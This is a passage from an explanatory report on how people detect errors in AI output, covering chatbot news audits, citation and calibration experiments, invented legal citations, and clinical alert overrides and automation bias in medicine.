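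Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found omissions like this in real answers. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and rated the answers to 22 of those questions. Many answers were accurate, but where rules differ between the UK's four nations, several chatbots gave one answer as though it applied everywhere. Some also presented outdated information as current and attributed claims to sources inconsistently.

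A real source may not support the claim it is cited for. An EBU and BBC toolkit for classifying errors in news answers lists invented sources and links separately from inaccurate or unverifiable claims about what a source contains. This distinction matters because users can detect an invented source as soon as they open the link, but a real page from a respected publisher looks reassuring, and they have to read it to find out whether it supports the claim.

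The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, audited AI assistants' news answers with the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major errors of accuracy. So at least 11% had a serious sourcing problem but no major factual error, and a reader who checked the links in those answers might have rejected something true. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

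The broadcasters have a stake in the result, since the EBU and BBC used the report to call for more control over how AI assistants use publishers' work. The figures are more than a year old, and the models have since changed a lot. The study doesn't seem to have been repeated in 2026. In July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 results, alongside a survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news.

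### Whether links help people catch errors

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of links in an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta suggested an answer and was right half the time. The researchers picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers tended to look plausible. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with three links, and some with both.

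| What people saw | Answered correctly when the AI was right | Answered correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether or not it was right, much as in the older experiments on explainable AI. Links without an explanation helped people both when the answer was right and when it was wrong. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the benefit on wrong answers, perhaps because a fluent paragraph made people feel they didn't need to look further.

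The best design depends on how often the AI is right. Averaged over the experiment, links alone gave the highest accuracy, at 52.6%. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be about 74% with links and an explanation, and 69% with links alone. A company that measured only average accuracy with such a model would therefore add the explanation, even though its users would catch fewer of the model's mistakes.

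Most people (189 of the 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them. People chose whether to click, so some of the gap may reflect who was more careful. Across all the questions with links, people who opened one spent 2.1 minutes on the question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who didn't.

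Even among people who opened a link, 63% gave the wrong answer when Theta was wrong, although every source was real and relevant. A reader given a link to a whole web page still has to find the right passage and interpret it. Jain and colleagues gave their raters verbatim quotations, which may have worked better because the raters didn't have to search for the passage.

Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions that people could spot without opening a source link. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People still agreed with the self-contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

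### Links as reassurance

Links can make people more confident even when most of their answers are wrong. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, people rated their confidence at 5.43 out of 7 with links and 4.92 without them. Fewer than a third of their answers with links were correct.

If people are responding partly to the presence of a citation, an irrelevant one might also reassure them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations from a web search on the answer, while others got random ones from earlier participants' questions. Average trust was 7.73 without a citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five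 could easily be chance.

The study is decent evidence that citations raise trust a little, but it only weakly supports the abstract's claim that even random citations do. In the main analysis, a relevant citation added about 0.39 points to trust and a random one about 0.13. When people had looked at the random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. The analysis also treats roughly 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so even the main result is less certain than its published margin of error suggests.

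People in this experiment could "check" a citation by moving the mouse over its number to see the web address. They did so for only 9.8% of the answers with citations. They were more likely to look when they trusted the answer less, so people are less likely to check a wrong answer if it is convincing.

Readers can also judge a source by its name. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026), an article in the trade publication Press Gazette, describes a survey in which people's trust in AI answers depended on which news organisations the answers cited. Relying on a publisher's reputation is a sensible way to save effort if the chatbot reports the publisher accurately. Otherwise, the publisher's name lends credibility to a claim the publisher never made.

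### How often people open links in ordinary use

People open links even less often in ordinary use than in experiments. The Pew Research Center tracked nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, people clicked a source inside an AI summary only about 1% of the time. They clicked an ordinary search result after 8% of searches that produced a summary, compared with 15% of searches that didn't.

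People are probably often right not to open the sources. Someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg loses little if the summary is slightly wrong, so checking the source isn't worth the effort. Click rates would be more worrying if they were equally low for medical or financial questions, but the overall figure doesn't show whether they are.

People report more clicking than Pew observed. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Both figures can be right, because Pew studied Google rather than ChatGPT, and someone who opens one link in a hundred can truthfully say that they click on links. But the difference shows why a survey is a poor substitute for recording what people do.

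People also seem to open sources more often when they are being watched. Before their main online experiment, Kim and colleagues had 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud to a researcher. These participants opened sources at a rate of 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. The tasks differed, so observation may not explain the whole gap, but a company that tests its citations by watching people use them will probably overestimate how much users check.

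### Calibration, with a small example

If people open only a few links, knowing which answers are most likely to be wrong would help them. A system can show them this only if its confidence matches its accuracy. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) defines miscalibration as a systematic mismatch between a model's confidence and reality, and treats confident false answers as one form of it. The paper argues that the problem goes well beyond question answering, because agents repeatedly have to decide whether to act, look for more evidence or ask for help.

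A system is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, 60% of the time when it is 60% confident, and so on. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions with these results:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct answers | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 10 points |
| 60% | 50 | 30 (60%) | none |

Researchers often summarise such results as the expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is 5 points.

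A chatbot can be well calibrated without helping readers decide which answers to check. Another chatbot might also get 70 of the 100 questions right and state 70% confidence every time. Its calibration error would be zero, but readers couldn't use its confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. The chatbot in the table is less well calibrated but more useful, because 20 of its 30 mistakes are among the answers with 60% confidence. A reader who checked only those would look at half of the answers and could catch two-thirds of the mistakes.

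A second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The chatbot in the table scores 0.62, and the one that always states 70% scores 0.5.

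### What the model knows and what the reader can tell

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used both measures to compare models with their readers. They measured a model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned internally to possible answers, which ordinary users don't see. Across the experiments, 301 people read a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that it was right.

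The models' internal confidence had an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' normal explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old, but the result shows that a model's internal confidence can contain useful information about its reliability that its wording doesn't convey. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

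Researchers varied the length of a chatbot's explanations and whether the wording was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of confidence. But long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, where 0.5 means guessing, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, a difference that could be due to chance. A company that trains its chatbot to give thorough answers may therefore raise users' trust without giving them better grounds for it.

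People gave lower estimates when the model wrote that it wasn't sure. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the model's stated confidence matched its internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across those experiments, when participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful is useful only to someone who can look up the correct answer, ask an expert or avoid acting on the doubtful one.

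A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. The firm's published rates vary widely between models.

This kind of hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, when it can't answer correctly. It is easily mistaken for the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose one model can answer 90 of 100 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to half of the rest. Its hallucination rate is 50%, but only 5 of its 95 answers are wrong, or about 5%. Another model can answer only 60 correctly and gives wrong answers to a tenth of the rest. Its hallucination rate is 10%, but 4 of its 64 answers are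 wrong, or about 6%. The rate is still useful because readers most need a warning when a model can't answer correctly. The large differences between models also suggest that frequent guessing is partly a result of developers' training choices and not unavoidable.

### Marking the doubtful parts

A confidence score for a whole answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tried marking individual figures. They first measured the size of the problem by having 90 people choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. About half the participants used a traditional search engine, and the rest an AI search tool based on GPT-3.5, which answered in prose without links.

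People using the AI tool took 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for people using traditional search, and the two groups were about equally accurate on the first four choices. The fifth choice involved a Toyota 4Runner, and the model tended to give its cargo space with the seats up instead of down. Only 47% of people with the AI tool got this choice right, compared with 93% of people with traditional search. The two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally, so most of the people the AI misled didn't notice.

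For the fifth choice, asking the AI tool for the parts of the comparison separately worked much better than trusting one finished comparison. Of the 51 people with the tool, 30 asked a single question, and the 23 of them who got a wrong answer all chose the wrong car. The 11 people who split the problem into four or more questions all got accurate figures and chose correctly, though they presumably didn't split it to catch errors. Nobody who received an incorrect response asked again.

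In a second experiment, 120 people used a tool based on GPT-3. One version had no colours, one marked measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and one also marked the other measurements in green. On the difficult choice, accuracy was 26% without colours, 53% with red marks only and 58% with both colours. The marks worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. People asked relatively few extra questions when the first answer had been right, so the marks didn't simply make everyone more suspicious.

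This is the best result for any confidence display in these studies, but the researchers designed the test so that the marks would be right. They gave the model the true measurements for everything except the first question about the difficult choice, so its correct figures came with high confidence and its mistakes with low confidence. A real model can give a wrong figure with high confidence, and a green mark would probably make matters worse. Even with nearly ideal marks, more than 40% of people chose the wrong car.

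The same kind of signal failed when researchers applied it to computer code. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), 30 programmers fixed three short AI-written programs, each containing errors. One display highlighted code to which the model had given a low probability. Another highlighted code that programmers were most likely to change, based on corrections that nine other programmers had already made to the same programs.

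| | No highlights | Low-probability code highlighted | Code likely to need editing highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task, with a limit of 10 minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |

Highlighting low-probability code didn't help. People were significantly faster when the highlights marked code that was likely to be edited than when they marked low-probability code. The differences in tests passed look large, but with only 30 people they could be due to chance.

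The low-probability display failed because a model can give a piece of text a low probability either when it is uncertain which answer is right or when several answers would do. A programmer could call a variable "total", "sum" or "result", so each name gets a low probability even though all of them work. In one task, the display highlighted ordinary words such as "class" and "return", but the only change needed to pass the tests was to delete a stray zero. A car's cargo space has one correct value, so a low probability for the next digit is more likely to reflect uncertainty about the fact.

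The better highlights were close to an answer key, because they came from people who had fixed those exact programs. A commercial tool would be less accurate, because it would have to predict the edits from programmers' past behaviour. Even the better highlights missed an error. Deleting the stray zero satisfied all the tests available to the programmers, but the program still failed in a rare case that no test covered. People who treat highlights as a complete list of problems would miss errors like that one.

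### Invented citations in court

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database compiled by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, typically a citation to a case that doesn't exist. According to Vaquill AI, a legal-software vendor, the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Such citations reach courts even though lawyers ought to be unusually good at checking them. Lawyers have access to databases of real cases, their opponents have every reason to look for mistakes, and a court can punish them.

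The penalties can be fairly mild. In a case described in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered them to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice, but still granted part of their motion. Charlotin told AFP that a lawyer's credibility may be "in tatters" after such a mistake, though some still win because they were right about the law.

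Even so, looking up a cited case seems worthwhile. Suppose 1 citation in 100 is invented, a search would certainly expose it, and the only loss is a $1,000 fine. Each search is then worth $10, roughly the cost of a minute or two of a lawyer's time. If 1 citation in 20 is invented, each search is worth $50. The damage to a lawyer's reputation should make a search worth much more, although the chance that nobody would notice the invented citation reduces its value.

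These sources offer little direct evidence about why some lawyers skip the search, so the explanations that follow are mostly guesses. One is that lawyers underestimate the chance that a citation is invented. The judge in AFP's report wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse", but people can know about a risk in general and not think of it when they look at a particular citation. Participants in Skitka's flight simulations often followed their aid even though they knew it could be wrong.

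The appearance of a legal citation may make this worse. A chatbot can invent the names of the parties, a volume, a page number and a judge. Before chatbots, inventing all this would have taken deliberate fraud, so a complete citation was good evidence that somebody had found a real case. The lawyer who signs a document may also not have drafted it, and the citations go unchecked if the signer and the drafter each rely on the other to check them.

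Some lawyers may also believe their software has already done the checking. Many legal research tools search a collection of real documents before they answer, which should reduce hallucinations. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which such tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. If lawyers think the rate is close to zero, skipping the check seems reasonable to them.

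Confirming that a case exists is also easier than confirming that it supports the argument, which requires reading the decision and checking whether later courts have overruled it. For a document with 30 citations, this could take a day or more, much of the time the chatbot was supposed to save. The library also mentions a change to court rules that requires filers to verify that the cited authorities both exist and "are accurately cited". The second requirement is much harder to meet and would be harder for a court to enforce.

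Charlotin's database can't show how common these problems are. It covers only cases in which a court discussed the problem, and Charlotin notes that it doesn't track all fake citations. It misses fake citations that nobody noticed and those that lawyers corrected before a judge wrote about them. It probably also underrepresents real cases that a chatbot misdescribed, since an opponent can spot a nonexistent case much faster than a subtle misreading. The database also doesn't show how many lawyers used AI and checked everything properly, so its 2,184 cases can't be used to determine whether lawyers rarely check or nearly always do.

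## Warnings and AI advice in hospitals

For more than two decades, researchers have counted how often doctors dismiss software warnings that interrupt their decisions. In many studies, they have also reviewed patients' records to judge whether the doctors were right to dismiss the warnings. Hospitals have since added AI systems that read scans, suggest diagnoses and draft replies to patients. Trials of these systems show how well professionals catch errors in their own field.

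### How a drug-interaction alert works

When a doctor enters a prescription into a hospital's ordering system, the software checks the new drug and the patient's other drugs against a database of pairs known to interact. If it finds a pair above the severity level the hospital has chosen, a window interrupts the order and names the two drugs and the danger. The doctor can cancel the new drug, stop the old one or override the alert, often by picking a reason from a menu.

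Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed, so an alert about this pair is correct in general. But whether the doctor should change the prescription depends on the patient, and the software often lacks the relevant facts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) lists reasons doctors gave for overriding alerts: the patient had already tolerated the combination, the treatment would be short, the medication list was out of date, or the way of giving the drug made an interaction unlikely.

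A "false" alert in medicine is often accurate but doesn't call for a different prescription. Such alerts are common because most patients who get a risky pair of drugs come to no harm. Low base rates also cause false alerts in other warning systems.

### How often doctors override alerts, and how often they are right

Doctors override most drug-interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled the published studies and found an override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. A smaller meta-analysis of 16 articles, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90%.

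These rates don't show how many of the overrides were mistakes. To find out, pharmacists or doctors review a sample of patients' records and judge each override against clinical guidelines. Poly and colleagues collected 23 studies, many of which had done this:

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
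| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug risky for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Drug or dose unsuitable for weak kidneys | 74–97% | 12–88% |

(The review's own summary gives 27% as the lowest figure for kidney alerts, but one of its studies found 12%.)

Doctors seem to be mostly right when they override allergy alerts, which makes those alerts good candidates for cutting back. For drug interaction alerts, the share of overrides judged appropriate varies so widely between studies that an average would mean very little. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but each research team wrote its own criteria, so some of the variation probably reflects differences in standards rather than in doctors' decisions.

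Two studies of outpatient care show why the override rate is a poor measure of safety. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Doctors overrode 60% of them, and reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers 4,120 alerts about drugs and kidney function. Doctors overrode 78.2%, and only 29.4% of the sampled overrides were appropriate. If the samples were representative, 1,000 alerts of each kind would work out like this:

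| | Interaction alerts | Kidney alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 400 | 218 |
| Overridden appropriately | 409 | 230 |
| Overridden inappropriately | 191 | 552 |

The override rates differ by less than a third, but doctors made nearly three times as many inappropriate overrides of kidney alerts. The figures are rough, particularly for interaction alerts, where the reviewers sampled only the 62 doctors with the highest override rates. More than a fifth of the inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts raised the risk of serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction.

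The kidney study also found evidence consistent with alert fatigue. The 40 prescribers who each received more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while those who received 20 or fewer overrode about 70%. Fatigue could explain the difference, but so could differences in their patients. A specialist who treats many patients with stable kidney disease will see the same alert repeatedly and may have good reason to override it each time.

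The reasons that doctors select from the menu when they override an alert don't show whether they considered it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts, most often selecting "Will Monitor as Recommended". Doctors would choose that reason whether they had planned blood tests or just wanted to close the window. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that researchers can learn little about fatigue from such reasons and have no consistent way of measuring it.

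It isn't clear that the alerts protect patients much, even when doctors heed them. Although hospitals have used the alerts for decades, *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found only eight studies, seven of them randomised trials, that compared care with and without them. The alerts roughly doubled the odds that doctors changed their prescribing, but they didn't significantly reduce harm from interactions. The odds ratio for harm was 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 1.34, so the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in harm to a moderate increase.

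### Fewer alerts, ranked alerts and hard stops

One remedy is to show fewer alerts. One urban medical centre stopped showing interaction alerts below the "severe" level, and the share of orders that set off any medication alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. This helps only if doctors then pay more attention to the alerts that remain, but the 2024 meta-analysis found that override rates stayed high even after hospitals had cut the number of alerts significantly.

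The best test comes from a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes its design. Software in these units began to show alerts only for drug combinations that are high-risk in intensive care, where staff already monitor patients closely. All the units switched to the new alerts, but at different times and in a random order, so the researchers could compare units before and after the change while allowing for general trends.

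The trial included 9,887 patients. Per 1,000 doses given, patients received 26.2 high-risk combinations with the tailored alerts and 35.6 without. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12%. This is modest, but the trial measured what patients received, which most studies of alerts don't. But only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before. In the other four, the trial compared a few alerts with none, so the 12% doesn't isolate the effect of removing the less useful ones.

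Another remedy is to sort alerts into tiers, so that the most dangerous drug combinations look different from the rest. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two academic hospitals that used the same interaction database. One ranked its alerts by severity and the other showed them all the same way. Doctors complied with 29% of alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, they complied with 100% at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the other.

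The 100% figure is limited evidence for tiers because the hospital that used them had made its most severe alerts hard stops, which block the order and force doctors to comply unless they find another way to place it. But doctors there also accepted more of the middle-tier alerts, which they could override. Tiers therefore seem to help, although other differences between the two hospitals could explain the results.

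Making doctors answer an alert isn't enough on its own to get them to follow it. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared an alert that clinicians had to answer with a standard passive one, for clinicians who prescribed warfarin together with an anti-inflammatory painkiller. With either type, clinicians dropped the drug after only about a quarter of the alerts.

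*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial in which the same team went further, using a nearly hard stop against prescribing warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals took part, almost all of them resident doctors. For half of them, a window blocked the order with a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. To go ahead, a clinician had to phone the pharmacy or enter that the antibiotic was to prevent one particular kind of pneumonia. For the other half, a pharmacist phoned to warn about the bleeding risk, which was the hospitals' existing practice.

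With the block in place, clinicians dropped the drug after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%). In the comparison group, they dropped it on 20 of the 148 occasions when the alert would have appeared (13.5%). The block's effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but some difference remained at the end.

The hospitals' ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients had gone without drugs they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient didn't get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The researchers found no infections or clots caused by the delays. Still, the alerts had involved only 52 patients, so about 1 in 13 had a delay or omission that the board considered serious. The board had originally questioned whether it was ethical to deny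 the comparison group an alert that seemed so obviously useful.

The trial counted a warning as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, even if the clinician had given up on a drug that the patient urgently needed. When people can't easily override a warning, false alarms lead to wrong actions, so the warning needs to be far more accurate than one they can override. Whether this warning did more good than harm is still unknown, because the trial did not measure how many bleeds it prevented.

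### When AI advice is wrong

Drug alerts interrupt doctors who have already made a decision, and the danger is that doctors will ignore good warnings. An AI system that reads a scan or proposes a diagnosis gives its opinion before the doctor has decided, so the danger is instead that the doctor will follow bad advice.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and sort them into the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

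| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of the images wrong. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy with a good AI system might conclude that its junior staff were as capable as its senior staff. The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have read the same 12 images alone, and some of those images may have been hard even without a wrong suggestion. The very experienced group was very small.

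Errors in ordinary text seem to get past doctors just as easily. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025), 20 primary care doctors answered simulated patient messages with the help of AI-written drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Doctors often fit this routine work in between appointments, and a fluent draft gives them little reason to stop. Unlike when reading a mammogram, the doctors could check most of the draft against the patient's record.

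Training doctors in the weaknesses of AI doesn't solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors worked through six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The recommendations were all correct for one group, but contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other.

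The doctors who got some flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. Since only half of their cases came with flawed advice, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. These doctors knew the chatbot could be wrong and were free to ignore it.

The same group then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 72 trained doctors to work with or without two cues. Each doctor received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One cue showed how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark. The other gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour, based on the average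 judgement of three language models from different families. Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is encouraging, because a colour is quick to read and, unlike a hard stop, leaves the doctor free to disagree. But the trial probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers inserted the mistakes into ChatGPT's advice, and the other models had no particular tendency to make the same ones. When a chatbot makes its own mistake, perhaps because the usual textbook description is misleading, other models may well make it too and show a green light. The trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues, because every doctor in the treatment group got both.

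### Where AI support has improved care

Because AI systems in medicine are often right, a trial that plants errors in half of the cases shows how doctors handle wrong advice but can't show whether they would be better off without the AI.

The strongest evidence that AI can help comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard screening or to a version in which AI first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of the images, while two read those with the highest scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas in the high-risk images for the radiologists.

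*The Lancet* published the final results in January 2026. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Between screening rounds, 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group were diagnosed with cancer, compared with 1.76 in the standard group. An earlier reading might have caught many of these cancers. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but the result was enough to establish that screening with AI was no worse. An earlier analysis of the trial found that screening with AI required 44% fewer readings.

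These results are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues. In the Swedish trial, AI mainly determined where radiologists spent their time, and a second radiologist still read the most suspicious images. A false alarm led to an extra reading, which takes fairly little time. In the laboratory experiment, the AI proposed the answer itself, and nobody else looked at the image afterwards.

Evidence on chatbots is more mixed. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone did considerably better than either group, so the doctors were often failing to use good advice. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a later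 trial of 60 doctors with AI training, those with a chatbot scored 71.4% and those without scored 42.6%. Training may have helped, but the low score without the chatbot suggests that the cases or the conditions were also harder.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) evaluated a tool during real patient visits in Kenyan clinics, rather than on written cases. The tool, built on an OpenAI model, ran in the background while clinicians filled in patients' records. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a moderate concern, which the clinician could read or ignore, and red for a possible danger to the patient. Only red interrupted the clinician's work. Across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, as judged by independent doctors.

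The study, a collaboration between OpenAI and the company that runs the clinics, didn't find a significant difference in how patients fared. At first, clinicians left many red warnings unresolved, about as often as colleagues who couldn't see them. They began resolving more than those colleagues only after the clinics started coaching staff and measuring how they used the tool. Tiered warnings and a sensible interface were apparently not enough until managers also showed that they wanted staff to act on the warnings.

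### Whether doctors lose skill

Even if AI improves care while doctors use it, they may become worse at working without it, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) looked for this effect among specialists at four centres in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but doctors still did some procedures without it.

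The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a statistically significant drop of six percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. If AI caused the drop, routine use had made experts noticeably worse at finding adenomas on their own within about three months.

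There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused all of it. After AI was introduced, patients were not randomly assigned to procedures with or without it, so doctors may have used it for the patients in whom they most expected to find something. The centres also became much busier, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI.

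The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also lower than the 28.4% the doctors had achieved before they had AI. Loss of skill could explain this only if the doctors had declined so much that the AI's highlighting of growths didn't make up for it. A change in patients or workload seems at least as likely, since it would lower the rates both with and without AI.

The study therefore justifies a more rigorous one. Researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with AI always, never or on alternate weeks, then test all of them without it at regular intervals. For now, the hypothesis is plausible, and hospitals have reason to take it seriously because a doctor who can no longer find growths unaided can't notice when the AI misses one.

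### Checkability as a legal test in the United States

In US law, a clinician's ability to check a piece of software can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, Congress exempted some decision software from the definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, software has to meet four conditions:

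1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, and doesn't replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

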